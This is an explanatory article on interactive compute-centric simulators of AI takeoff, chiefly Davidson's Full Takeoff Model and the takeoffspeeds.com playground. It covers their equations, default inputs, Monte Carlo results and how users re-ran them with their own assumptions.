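# Interactive simulators of AI takeoff and AI-driven growth

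## What a compute-centric simulator is

A compute-centric simulator is a computer model of the future of AI in which the computing power used to train and run AI systems drives everything else. The user enters assumptions on a web page, such as how much computation it would take to train an AI that can do any cognitive work, or how quickly research makes algorithms more efficient. The program then simulates the years ahead and plots the abilities of AI, the efficiency of chips and algorithms and, in some versions, the size of the world economy. Several research groups built such tools between 2023 and 2026, mostly to study AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating a modest share of human work to automating all of it.

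### Effective compute

Developers train modern AI systems by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips. Researchers count these in FLOP (floating-point operations). The count alone is a poor measure of progress, because a better algorithm reaches the same result with fewer operations. The simulators therefore track *effective compute*, which is the number of operations multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If a company buys ten times as many chips and its researchers find algorithms three times as efficient, its effective compute grows by a factor of thirty.

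The unit needs a reference year. Tom Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, counts in FLOP at the efficiency of 2020 algorithms, so a single operation in 2025 may be worth ten. Davidson also splits the physical part in two, which gives

$$\text{effective compute} = \text{software efficiency} \times \text{FLOP per dollar} \times \text{dollars spent}$$

Since the three factors multiply, their growth rates add. A simulator can project algorithms, chip prices and budgets separately and sum the results.

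The case for measuring AI this way rests largely on scaling laws, the regular relationship between the amount of computation used in training and the resulting performance. In *GATE* (2025), the technical paper behind one of the simulators, the research institute Epoch AI cites studies in which the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 9 to 16 months. Epoch AI concedes that the measure ignores the supply and quality of data, and that an algorithm may help more at one scale than at another. A deeper simplification is the assumption that new algorithms only reduce the computation AI needs, and never give it an ability that more chips would not eventually have given it.

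### From a guess about the brain to a date

The simulators developed from a report that had no feedback loops. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Ajeya Cotra (2020) tried to estimate when a developer could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with an impact at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution's. Cotra first had to estimate how much computation the training would take with 2020 algorithms. Nobody knew, so Cotra made several guesses, the "biological anchors", using the human brain as a reference point. A summary by Epoch AI lists them with their central values and the weight Cotra gave each.

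| Anchor | Central estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Computation in one human brain from birth to age 32 | $10^{28}$ | 5% |
| Brain-sized neural network, short horizon | $10^{32}$ | 15% |
| Brain-sized neural network, medium horizon | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 30% |
| Brain-sized neural network, long horizon | $10^{37}$ | 20% |
| Network with as many adjustable weights as the human genome has bytes | $10^{33}$ | 10% |
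| All computation in nervous systems over evolution | $10^{41}$ | 10% |
| More than all of these anchors suggest | none | 10% |

The "horizon" is roughly the amount of data needed to tell whether a change to the system made it better or worse. A model that predicts the next word needs very little, but one that must learn to run a long project could need months of experience, and each step of learning would then take far more computation. Cotra named the horizon as the biggest source of uncertainty, with anything from one second to several years plausible.

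The second half of the method estimated the year in which the required computation would become affordable. Cotra projected that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years, that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, and that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP. Cotra's median was 2052, which the report rounds to 2050.

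Scott Alexander's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, simplifies this to dividing a distance by a speed. GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about $10^{23}$ FLOP to train. If the target is $10^{35}$, the distance is twelve orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, the early pace that Alexander attributes to the forecast, covering that distance takes about 22 years. (Cotra's date is later because the trends slow as spending nears its cap.) Alexander reports that actual growth was 10.7-fold a year, which would cut the time to under 12 years. Most of the error came from algorithms, which improved about threefold a year rather than the forecast's roughly 30%. Cotra had said that this input had the least research behind it.

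### What the simulators added

In Cotra's calculation, nothing that AI does before the transformative model arrives can change the date. This is odd, since AI can write software and so could speed up its own development. The simulators replace some or all of the fixed trends with a feedback loop. AI automates some tasks, which makes the economy richer and helps pay for more chips. Automation also speeds up research on chips and algorithms. Both effects raise effective compute, so the next generation of AI automates more tasks.

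To run the loop, a program needs a rule that links effective compute to automation. Simulators usually place all the tasks in the economy on a line from 0 to 1, from the easiest for AI to the hardest. As effective compute grows, AI can perform tasks further along the line. Davidson counts only cognitive tasks and weights each by its economic value in 2020. AI could "readily" perform a task, by this definition, if organisations could profitably rearrange their work around the AI within a year.

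The rule then depends on two numbers. The AGI training requirement is the effective compute needed to train artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform every task on the line. The *FLOP gap* is how much more effective compute this takes than training AI that can perform the first share of the tasks, usually 20%. Davidson's best guesses are $10^{36}$ FLOP for all cognitive tasks and $10^{32}$ for the first 20%, a gap of four orders of magnitude. In *GATE*, the share of tasks AI can perform rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, starting from the small share it already performs. With Davidson's values, a system trained with $10^{34}$ FLOP is halfway across the gap and can perform about half of the remaining tasks.

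The evidence on the size of the gap is thin, and Davidson considers anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times the size of GPT-2's, and Davidson guesses that two more increases of that size, or about five orders of magnitude, might take AI from 20% to 100%. Comparisons of brain size and IQ suggest a gap of about two orders of magnitude, but they treat intelligence as a single scale. An AI can be very good at some tasks and very bad at others, which would let it automate a fifth of the economy long before the rest. There is a firmer upper bound if AI has not yet reached the 20% milestone, because the gap must then be smaller than the distance from today's largest training run to AGI. Davidson calls the 20% threshold fairly arbitrary, but 5% might reflect one lucky success such as self-driving cars, and at 50% the transformation would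 already be under way.

### Why the last tasks matter

Automating half of all tasks does not simply double output, and it does not make output unlimited either. How far it goes depends on whether plenty of automated work can make up for a shortage of human work. Economists describe this with a CES production function (for "constant elasticity of substitution"). Over a line of tasks it reads

$$Y = \left( \int_0^1 x_i^{\rho} \, di \right)^{1/\rho}$$

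Here $x_i$ is the amount of work that people and AIs put into task $i$, and $Y$ is the combined result. The substitution parameter $\rho$ sets how well work on one task can replace work on another. At $\rho = 1$ the formula adds up the work, so extra accounting fully makes up for missing plumbing. When $\rho$ is below zero, scarce tasks hold back the total, and they do so more strongly as $\rho$ falls. As $\rho$ approaches minus infinity, output comes to depend only on the scarcest task.

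Davidson works through a case with AI and human labour only. AI takes over half of the tasks, and the people who did them move to the other half. Output at least doubles, since each remaining task now has twice as many workers. If the supply of AI labour is also unlimited, output rises further, up to a ceiling of

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-x}\right)^{1 - 1/\rho}$$

times the original level, where $x$ is the automated share. Davidson's best guess of $\rho = -0.5$ makes the exponent 3 and the ceiling eightfold. With $\rho = -1$ the ceiling drops to fourfold. At 75% automation the first value allows a 64-fold rise and the second only 16-fold, so a modest disagreement about $\rho$ turns into a large one as automation proceeds.

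The same formula can describe a laboratory, with research progress in place of economic output. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the mathematical companion to Davidson's report, sets out three such formulas: one for goods and services, one for hardware research and one for software research. Each also includes capital, such as machines, which neither people nor AIs can replace. In software research, the capital is the chips that run experiments.

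### The law of research

More research effort has to turn into better chips and algorithms at some rate. For this the simulators borrow semi-endogenous growth theory, in which research drives progress but ideas get harder to find. In *GATE*, Epoch AI adapts the version that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. For software efficiency $S$ and research input $R$ it reads

$$\frac{\dot S}{S} = \theta \, S^{-\phi} R^{\lambda}$$

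The left side is the growth rate of $S$. On the right, $\theta$ sets the overall productivity of research. The exponent $\phi$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If it equals 1, every doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that the same research effort can sustain. A negative value would mean that past discoveries make new ones easier. The exponent $\lambda$ accounts for the effort wasted when many people work at once. If it equals 0.5, quadrupling the research input only doubles the speed of progress. Hardware follows the same equation with its own values of $\theta$, $\phi$ and $\lambda$.

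The ratio $r = \lambda / \phi$, the returns to research, matters most in the long run. Efficiency grows at a steady rate when growing research input exactly offsets the growing difficulty, which happens when $S$ grows $r$ times as fast as $R$. So each doubling of cumulative research input doubles efficiency $r$ times. Davidson estimates from historical data that $r$ is about 5 for hardware and 1.25 for software. With $r = 1.25$, if cumulative spending on software research grows by 25% a year, software efficiency grows by about 31% a year and doubles every 2.2 years.

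The ratio matters even more once AI does the research. Suppose AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and nothing else limits them. Better algorithms let the same chips do more research, so $R$ rises in proportion to $S$ and the growth rate becomes proportional to $S^{\lambda - \phi}$. Progress then accelerates if $r$ is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Davidson's software estimate is close enough to 1 that measurement error matters a great deal.

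### Parameters, assumptions and forecasts

Most of the symbols above are *parameters*, numbers that a user can set, often with a slider or an input box. A *structural assumption* is built into the equations, so a user can't change it with a slider. For example, a sceptic can raise the AGI training requirement from $10^{36}$ to $10^{40}$ FLOP, which moves the date of full automation later. But a sceptic who thinks that no amount of computation would be enough with the present kind of AI can't express that view by changing the number, because the framework assumes that some finite amount is enough.

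A simulator in its simplest form is deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same curves. This helps users learn what each input does, but it doesn't show how likely a path is. A Monte Carlo analysis runs the model thousands of times with inputs drawn at random from stated ranges, and reports the spread of results. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduced a website with a playground for single runs and a summary of 10,000 random ones. For the random runs, Davidson drew each input from a range between a conservative and an aggressive value. The spread therefore reflects Davidson's uncertainty about the inputs, but not any doubt about the equations.

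A compute-centric simulator's output is a conditional forecast, a statement of what would follow if the model's assumptions held. To get from the simulations to a personal estimate, Davidson added about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff in under a year, to allow for sudden jumps in ability, and otherwise lengthened the durations by about 30% for delays that the model ignores. In the launch post for its own simulator, *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI advised users to treat the results as a qualitative picture of how AI and the economy might interact, not as precise predictions.

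### The tools, 2023 to 2026

The first of these tools, the takeoffspeeds.com playground, went online in 2023. Davidson, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, designed its underlying Full Takeoff Model, and Epoch AI wrote the code. In March 2025, Epoch AI released GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model), which covers investment and the wider economy more fully.

Later in 2025 Forethought, a research organisation, released a much smaller calculator with three main parameters, which covers only software progress after AI has taken over AI research. Its companion, the *Speed-up calculator*, covers the case where this progress is not self-reinforcing and the supply of computation keeps growing. At the end of 2025 the AI Futures Project published the AI Futures Model, which replaces the comparison with the brain with a trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. The data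 for that trend come from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR published a smaller model of its own in response in 2026.

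## The takeoffspeeds.com playground and the Full Takeoff Model

The Full Takeoff Model, which Davidson designed at Open Philanthropy, starts from Cotra's estimate of the computation needed for transformative AI. Epoch AI, which wrote the code and opened takeoffspeeds.com in 2023, divides the site into three parts. The playground is a form for entering inputs, with graphs and tables that show the results. A reports page holds four finished analyses: a Monte Carlo analysis with Davidson's inputs, a second one in which AGI takes much less computation, a ranking of the inputs by importance, and a side-by-side comparison of scenarios. The last part is a mathematical description for readers who know some economics. Programmers can also skip the website, because the public code, Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model*, reads its inputs from a spreadsheet and can repeat all the analyses. (The code's front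 page warns visitors that it is unfinished and advises them not to look at it yet.)

Instead of choosing every number, users can load a conservative, best-guess or aggressive preset. A forum comment titled *Increased Parallelization Penalty, All Else Equal, Adds 5 Years to Timeline* puts full automation in 2027 under the aggressive preset and in 2040 under the best guess. "Aggressive" here means values that make takeoff faster, which don't always make AGI come sooner.

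### One step of the simulation

At each time step, the simulation calculates the effective compute of the largest training run, which determines the tasks AI can perform. Davidson sets the compute requirements for 20% and 100% of cognitive tasks, and the simulation fills in the other requirements using a method he calls "pretty hacky" in the full-length *Takeoff speeds report*.

The program also tracks the computing power available for running AIs. It counts a task as automated only when an AI can do it and enough copies can run to replace the people who do it. If a company trained an AI that could do half of all office work, but the world's chips could run only one copy, almost every office worker would keep their job.

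With Davidson's inputs, the number of copies rarely matters, because training an AI takes so much more computation than running it. If a developer trained AGI with $10^{36}$ FLOP over four months (about $10^7$ seconds), the chips would perform $10^{29}$ FLOP per second. If one AGI needs $10^{16}$ FLOP per second to run, the same chips could run ten trillion copies, which matches the figure Davidson gives. Copies become scarce only if training AGI takes very little computation. Because copies are usually plentiful, it does little harm that the program starts with 1.6 million people working on AI software in 2022, which Davidson considers 10 to 100 times too many.

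Next the program applies its three CES production functions, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. A simpler formula in the *Takeoff speeds report*, which leaves out the bottlenecks between tasks, makes the structure easier to see:

$$Y = K^{\alpha} \, L^{(1-\alpha)(1-f)} \, C^{(1-\alpha)f}$$

$K$ is capital, $L$ is human labour, and $C$ is the effective compute that runs AIs. The automated share of cognitive tasks is $f$. The exponent $\alpha$ is the share of work that only capital can do, which Davidson sets at 0.5 for the whole economy and 0.3 for hardware research. When $f$ is zero, the formula is a textbook one with capital and labour. As $f$ rises, the weight shifts from human labour to effective compute, which grows much faster.

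The formula also gives the amount of automation needed for explosive growth. AI's contribution to growth is $(1-\alpha) f$ times the growth rate of effective compute. If effective compute grows at 100% a year and AI has automated 60% of cognitive tasks, AI adds $0.5 \times 0.6 \times 100 = 30$ percentage points to the growth of gross world product. In research, AI overtakes rising human effort sooner as the main source of growth, when it has automated about a quarter of the tasks.

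These thresholds are somewhat higher in the actual simulation, where the tasks still left to people limit the total, as does capital. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AGIs, with no additional machines, would raise world output only about sixfold but would speed up hardware research about a hundredfold.

The results then feed into the next step. Better software takes effect at once, since existing chips can run it. Better hardware takes longer because the default delay between designing a chip and selling it is one year, and factories must then produce enough new chips to matter alongside the old ones. A larger economy also buys more chips. If automation raises economic growth from 3% to 7% a year, spending on the largest training run also grows four percentage points faster. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* states that human labour and total factor productivity (roughly,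 the general level of technology) follow paths fixed in advance, so AI does not affect them. Without AI, they would make the economy grow at about 3% a year.

### Wake-up

Davidson thought that companies and governments in 2023 were investing far too little in AI given what it could earn. Davidson estimated that investment in AI hardware and software was in the tens of billions of dollars, while systems short of AGI could add tens of trillions a year to the world economy. "Wake-up" is when investors notice this potential, after which spending grows about as fast as factories and the supply of skilled people allow.

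The program needs an exact trigger for wake-up. The report's main text sets it at the point where AI could readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a forum post about the report, Davidson equates 6% with about $3 trillion of economic value a year. However, a footnote in the edition on Open Philanthropy's website gives the trigger as 3%.

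The biggest change after wake-up is in the share of the world's AI chips used for a single training run. The *Takeoff speeds report* puts the realistic maximum at 10% of a year's global computation, which a developer could reach by using 30% of the world's chips for four months. In 2022 the largest known run was three to four orders of magnitude below that maximum, though Davidson expected the difference to shrink to one or two by 2030. Developers could reach the maximum without new chip factories. If the FLOP gap is also small, one company that buys most of a manufacturer's output for a year could cross the whole gap at once.

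Davidson's documents are inconsistent about how fast the share would rise. In one place it triples every year, which is an order of magnitude every two years. Elsewhere the growth rate is about 75%, which only doubles it each year. Davidson thought the share could conceivably rise by anything from one order of magnitude in four years to two in a single year.

Once the share reaches its cap, training runs can grow only as fast as the world's supply of chips. Davidson had no direct evidence of how fast that supply could grow in an all-out effort, so he looked at examples of industries under pressure. The revenue of TSMC, the leading contract manufacturer of chips, had grown at 14% to 29% a year. Munitions production in the Second World War mostly grew at 20% to 45% a year, but shells are much simpler to make than processors, and a chip factory takes two to five years to build. Davidson settled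 on 22% a year from this evidence, or a doubling about every three years.

Hardware progress responds slowly to increased spending because it depends on all past research, not just this year's budget. If annual spending growth suddenly rises from 5% to 17%, cumulative spending takes about eight years to grow faster than 10% a year. FLOP per dollar therefore keeps doubling about every three years at first, although the faster growth would eventually cut the doubling time to nine months. Davidson worried that this was too cautious, since a real wake-up might cause budgets to jump suddenly.

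### The default inputs

The table lists the main defaults. Most of the defaults date from 2022 and 2023, and people who later re-ran the model replaced several of them. The growth rates are continuously compounded so the program can add them.

| Group | Input | Best guess, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of AI | AGI training requirement | $10^{36}$ FLOP |
| Difficulty of AI | FLOP gap | $10^4$ |
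| Difficulty of AI | Computation to run one AGI | $10^{16}$ or $10^{17}$ FLOP per second, depending on the document |
| Research | Software returns | 1.25 |
| Research | Hardware returns | 5.2 |
| Bottlenecks | Substitution parameter $\rho$ | −0.5 |
| Investment | Growth of software research inputs | 20% a year before wake-up, 25% after |
| Investment | Growth of hardware research inputs | 4% a year before wake-up, 17% after |
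| Investment | Growth of world spending on AI chips | 22% a year after wake-up |
| Limits | Largest training run's share of world compute | 10% |
| Limits | Spending on hardware research | 1% of world GDP (3% in the longer document) |

The website and Davidson's report give the same training requirement for AGI, $10^{36}$ FLOP, but the website states it in terms of 2022 algorithms and the report in terms of 2020 algorithms. Davidson started from Cotra's median of $10^{35}$ FLOP for transformative AI and raised it by one order of magnitude because AI that can do every cognitive task is probably harder to build.

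Davidson estimated the returns to research by dividing the growth rate of output by the growth rate of cumulative research input. Operations per dollar on graphics processors, the chips most used for AI, grew at 28% a year between 2006 and 2022, while cumulative research spending grew at 5.4%, which gives a value of 5.2. The same method gives 6.7 for 1970 to 2018, so hardware research seems to have become less productive. The program lowers the returns further as chips approach physical limits.

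The software figure is much less certain. OpenAI had found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, halved every 16 months, a growth rate in efficiency of 52%. The economist Tamay Besiroglu's counts of authors in computer vision suggested that research input grew at about 20%. This gives returns of about 2.5, which Davidson halved to 1.25, following Cotra's argument that researchers on an image benchmark can quickly see what works and nobody building AGI for the first time will have such good feedback.

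The worry is reasonable, but the correction is rough and makes a large difference, since 2.5 is far above the threshold of 1 for accelerating progress and 1.25 is only a little above it. Davidson estimated that the higher value would bring AGI about three years closer. The Monte Carlo analysis allows values from 0.8 to 5.

### How Davidson estimated the FLOP gap

Davidson estimated the gap between an AI that could do 20% of the world's cognitive work and one that could do all of it by combining eight kinds of indirect evidence, each with a weight from 1 to 5. He could not measure the gap directly because nobody had trained either AI.

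| Evidence | Gap in orders of magnitude | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| AGI training requirement | 12 at most | 5 |
| Limits of AI in 2022 | 9 at most | 3 |
| Longer training horizons for harder tasks | more than 5 | 2 |
| Differences between kinds of task | about 5 | 4 |
| Progress within one kind of task | about 5 | 3 |
| Brain size across species | about 3 | 2 |
| Brain size and IQ in humans | 2 to 3 | 3 |
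| Difficulty of automating part of a job | smaller than otherwise | 4 |

The upper limits are based on the state of AI at the time. Google's language model PaLM was trained with about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, roughly twelve orders of magnitude less than the assumed requirement for AGI. Davidson also judged, from using GPT-2 and GPT-3, that a model trained with 300 times as much compute as PaLM would still be able to perform fewer than 20% of cognitive tasks. The gap would therefore start above $10^{27}$ FLOP and span at most nine orders of magnitude.

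A rough economic extrapolation suggests a later start. Every two years, the value AI added to the economy seemed to double and the largest training runs grew about tenfold. If AI in 2022 could readily do 1% of cognitive work, it would need four to five doublings to reach 20%, and by then training runs would have passed $3 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP.

The case for a wide gap is that some tasks are much easier for AI than others. Lukas Finnveden extrapolated the scores of GPT models on a set of language benchmarks, and the easiest benchmark passed 90% with about four or five orders of magnitude less computation than the hardest. Davidson lowered this to three because newer training methods used computation more efficiently, then added two back because jobs vary far more than language tests do. Games show a similar spread. AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II, is about the same size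 as the first GPT model but took some 20,000 times as much computation to train.

Other evidence suggests that AI could cross the human range quickly. In Go, about 2,800 rating points separate an intermediate amateur from the world's best player. Each doubling of the computation used to train AlphaGo added 300 to 700 points, so closing that gap would take four to nine doublings, or one to three orders of magnitude more computation. But Davidson gave more weight to the fact that an economy, unlike Go, involves many kinds of work.

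The argument from IQ is the most speculative. Studies suggest that a 10% larger brain is associated with about 4.5 more IQ points. A tenfold increase in size is about 24 successive increases of 10%, which would add about 110 points, enough to go from an IQ of 45 to 155. If the computation needed for training grows with the square of an AI's size, this would take 100 times as much computation, or two orders of magnitude more. Davidson himself raises the good objection that a pocket calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which a person with an IQ of 45 can't do.

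The gap may also be narrow for a practical reason. A job such as preparing a presentation consists of many connected steps, and an AI that can do only some of them may not be worth reorganising the work for. Companies usually take decades to make such changes. If AI goes from 20% to 100% within a few years, they won't have time, and the first AI that is useful in most jobs may already be close to one that can do them entirely.

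Davidson's weighted estimate was four orders of magnitude. It falls to two or three if training AGI takes only $10^{30}$ FLOP, and rises to five or six if it takes $10^{38}$ or more. The calculation averages eight estimates, but Davidson chose the weights by personal judgement and adjusted several of the estimates by guesswork, so it contains hardly any measurement of economic tasks.

### The best-guess run

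With a gap of four orders of magnitude, the length of takeoff depends on how quickly training runs grow. Davidson first ignores everything AI does to speed up its own development. Larger budgets and better technology then raise effective compute by about half an order of magnitude a year on average, so takeoff lasts eight years. The full simulation, with delays and other complications but still without automation, gives about twelve years. Letting AI automate research and production shortens this to about five.

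A small piece of mathematics in the footnotes to Open Philanthropy's edition explains most of this speed-up. Let $x$ be the share of tasks that AI can't yet do, which falls from 1 to 0. Without automation, suppose that $x$ falls at a constant speed of 1, so the last 80% of the tasks takes 0.8 units of time. With automation, suppose that the speed is $1/x$ and keeps rising as fewer tasks remain. The same stretch then takes

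$$\int_0^{0.8} x \, dx = 0.32$$

units of time, which is 2.5 times faster. The simulation gives about the same ratio.

Automation also makes AGI arrive earlier. For a training requirement of $10^{36}$ FLOP, Cotra's method gives 2050 and Davidson's best-guess run of the Full Takeoff Model gives 2044. The difference is larger when AGI is harder to build. At $10^{39}$ FLOP, where Davidson also widens the gap to six orders of magnitude, Cotra's method gives 2062 and the Full Takeoff Model gives 2050, because useful AI arrives long before AGI and has more time to speed up its development.

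If the training requirement stays the same, a wider FLOP gap slows takeoff but brings AGI earlier, because the first 20% of tasks becomes easier to automate. Davidson concluded that AGI would probably have to be very hard to train, and the gap narrow, for it not to arrive by 2060.

The Full Takeoff Model also accounts for the fact that an AI can often do better by producing many answers and picking the best. OpenAI found that generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and choosing between them helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. With trillions of potential copies, developers could use a smaller training run and let the AI think for longer. Davidson guessed that this could cut the training needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude, and including it brings the best-guess date forward by about five years. This may explain why the playground's preset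 gives 2040 while Davidson's comparison with Cotra gives 2044, but neither source confirms it.

### Ten thousand random runs

In the 10,000 runs of the Monte Carlo analysis, half of the draws for each input except the AGI training requirement fall between the conservative value and the best guess, and half between the best guess and the aggressive value. Each half is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, as the footnotes to Open Philanthropy's edition explain. The training requirement follows Cotra's distribution, raised by one order of magnitude. Davidson also cut from 10% to 4% the chance that AGI needs more computation than all of evolution.

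The draws are correlated. If spending on software research grows quickly in a run, spending on hardware research usually does too, and a high training requirement tends to come with a wide gap. The program also rejects combinations that imply AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research, since these contradict the present. This removes many runs with a wide gap and lowers the median gap from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude.

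Full automation of cognitive work came before 2100 in 89% of the runs. The table compares the spread of results with that of the "aggressive" analysis, in which the median training requirement is about $10^{31}$ FLOP. Takeoff is the number of years from automating 20% of cognitive tasks in the general economy to automating 100%, for runs that reach 100% by 2100.

| Percentile | AGI | Full automation | Takeoff (years) | Full automation, aggressive | Takeoff, aggressive (years) |
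|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2025.2 | 2025.7 | 0.3 | 2024.8 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 2029.1 | 2029.6 | 0.8 | 2027.0 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 2032.2 | 2032.7 | 1.2 | 2028.6 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 2043.2 | 2043.3 | 2.9 | 2033.7 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 2070.6 | 2070.3 | 7.6 | 2044.1 | 3.9 |
| 90% | 2100 or later | 2100 or later | 12.5 | 2054.9 | 6.1 |
| 99% | 2100 or later | 2100 or later | 28.0 | 2100 or later | 20.0 |

AGI and full automation arrive at almost the same time, which confirms that a shortage of AI copies rarely delays full automation. Full automation can even come slightly before AGI, because many copies of a weaker AI can make up for a smaller training run.

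The median takeoff is 2.9 years, well below the five years in the best-guess run. Davidson says this is because the rejected draws make the typical gap narrower and because, in many runs, AI research is easier to automate than the rest of the economy. By the time AI can do 20% of ordinary cognitive work, it may already be doing 40% of the work in AI research, which Davidson thought would make research about 1.8 times as fast. The median takeoff is 4.3 years if it is measured instead from when AI can do 20% of the tasks in AI research to when it can do them all.

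The site gives inconsistent figures for its main result. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives medians of 2045 for AGI and 3.6 years for takeoff, while the reports and Davidson's summary give 2043 and 2.9 years. Epoch AI does not explain the difference there. It is small compared with the spread of the results, since the middle 80% of takeoffs ranges from ten months to more than twelve years.

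Cotra's method gives a median of 2053 with the same distribution of training requirements, so the additions to the model make the median about ten years earlier. Lowering the median training requirement by five orders of magnitude, as in the aggressive analysis, also brings full automation about ten years closer and shortens the typical takeoff to 1.7 years.

Davidson also reports how long the main quantities in these simulations take to double as full automation approaches. These doubling times show how abruptly things change, which dates alone do not. The table shows the medians in years.

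| Time before full automation | FLOP per dollar | Software efficiency | Gross world product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 3.1 | 2.9 | 21.1 |
| 5 years | 2.7 | 2.4 | 8.4 |
| 2 years | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 1 year | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Five years before the end, chips and algorithms are improving at a familiar pace, and economic growth has sped up, but the economy would still take eight years to double. A year before the end, it doubles in under nine months. Davidson warned that the economic figures are almost certainly too high because businesses in the model start using AI without delay. The acceleration in software is more plausible, since an AI developer can use its own systems in its research. Davidson expected the step from AGI to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every cognitive task, to take less than a year.

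After allowing for what the model leaves out, Davidson kept the median takeoff at three years but widened the range, with a 10% chance of less than four months and a 10% chance of more than twenty years.

### Which inputs matter most

For the parameter importance report, the program moves one input at a time from its conservative to its aggressive value and keeps the others at their best guesses. Davidson ranked the inputs by their effect on the speed of takeoff:

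1. the AGI training requirement
2. the FLOP gap
3. the parallelisation penalty, which sets how much faster research goes when more people work on it at once
4. the returns to software research
5. how much easier AI research is to automate than the general economy
6. how strongly the tasks that AI can't do hold back research
7. how far longer thinking can replace a larger training run

The two top-ranked inputs also have the least direct evidence. Hardware returns, which Davidson could estimate from decades of data, are not on the list. The ranking partly reflects this lack of evidence, because an input with a wide range can change the result more. Epoch AI itself calls the analysis "superficial". It also changes only one input at a time, so it can't show what happens when two change together.

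The parallelisation penalty surprised some users. In the playground it is a number between 0 and 1, and a lower value means extra researchers add less. *Increased Parallelization Penalty, All Else Equal, Adds 5 Years to Timeline* reports that lowering it from 0.7 to 0.1 delays full automation by about two years under the aggressive preset, about five years under the best guess, and even longer under the conservative one.

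"All else equal" is a strong condition here. The historical record shows how much progress a given growth in research produced, but not the separate effects of the penalty and the returns. The *Takeoff speeds report* points out that anyone who assumes a harsher penalty must also assume higher returns to match the same history. If a user changes only one of them, the model no longer fits that history.

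### What no input changes

AI's abilities in the Full Takeoff Model depend on a single quantity, the effective compute of the largest training run. Changing the inputs stretches or compresses the curve linking this quantity to automation, but the curve always rises smoothly. No setting produces a sudden breakthrough, or a period when a lack of data stops larger training runs from helping. Davidson gave a probability of about 6% to a sudden jump around the human level equal to more than ten years of AI progress at the earlier rate. A user can imitate a jump by making the gap very narrow, but this also delays the AI that speeds up research, and so changes the date.

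The model also assumes that AI takes over a task as soon as it readily could. It leaves out the year that "readily" allows for reorganising the work, as well as any delay caused by regulators, cautious managers or workers who want to keep their jobs. People whose tasks AI takes over move to other tasks at once. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson guessed that AI might need about three years to go from being able to do 20% of tasks to being able to do all of them, but that putting it to work, from 20% to more than 95% of tasks, would take about ten years if the AI did what people intended. The playground's graphs of economic growth are therefore much less reliable than its graphs of what AI can do.

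Investment follows fixed rules as well. Spending grows at one rate before wake-up and at another afterwards, until it reaches a cap. A user can change the rates, the trigger and the caps, but investors in the model never compare costs with expected profits. They keep increasing spending at the preset rate even if AI earns very little, and they don't invest earlier in anticipation of AGI. Davidson called these assumptions "hacky". Epoch AI's later model, GATE, replaces them with a planner that chooses how much to invest.

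## How people have re-run the Full Takeoff Model with their own numbers

Anyone who disagrees with Davidson about an input can change it in the playground and see how much it affects the results. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked on the AI Futures Model, did this in a comment on Davidson's January 2023 post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. He starts from the best-guess preset and makes the three changes below, of which only the first is essential.

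| Input | Davidson | Kokotajlo | Kokotajlo's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI training requirement | $10^{36}$ FLOP | $3 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP | Own median estimate |
| Returns to software research | 1.25 | 2.5 | Closer to the historical evidence, which Davidson had halved |
| FLOP gap | $10^4$ | $10^2$ | If AGI is easier to train, the gap is probably narrower |

With these numbers, AI automates 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, and what Kokotajlo calls the singularity happens in mid-2028. With the lower training requirement, AI that can do 20% of tasks takes $3 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP to train instead of $10^{32}$.

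The result was close to a story about the next five years that Kokotajlo had written almost two years earlier. This match supports the story less than it seems to, because Kokotajlo already had the same training requirement in mind when writing it. But the playground added yearly percentages, which readers could later compare with events.

Another commenter doubted that there would be enough chips to run the AIs, guessing that one AGI might need $100 million worth. The reply was that under the default settings, training an AGI takes about ten trillion times as much computation as running one for a working year. Kokotajlo's settings make that answer much weaker. If the AGI needs $10^{16}$ FLOP per second to run and training takes four months, the chips that trained it could run only about three million copies, not ten trillion.

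### Why one forecast was 28% and another 2%

In a 2023 exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, two people used the model to work out why they disagreed about AI timelines. One had written a post giving transformative AI a 2% chance of arriving before 2030. The other commented that Davidson's aggressive Monte Carlo analysis gives full automation about a 28% chance by then, with a median date of 2033.7. That analysis uses a median training requirement of $10^{31}$ FLOP, while the poster's median was about $10^{32}$. A difference of one order of magnitude in the training requirement could hardly explain a fourteenfold difference in probability, especially since transformative AI is a lower bar than full automation.

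The author answered that most of the difference came from things the model leaves out. Davidson's simulations assume that the model's equations are correct and that there is no war, no regulation and no agreement to slow down. The author also doubted that robots could go from unimpressive to extremely impressive in just a few years. With a requirement of $10^{33}$ FLOP, the model gave explosive growth in about 2032, and the author added roughly four years for robots.

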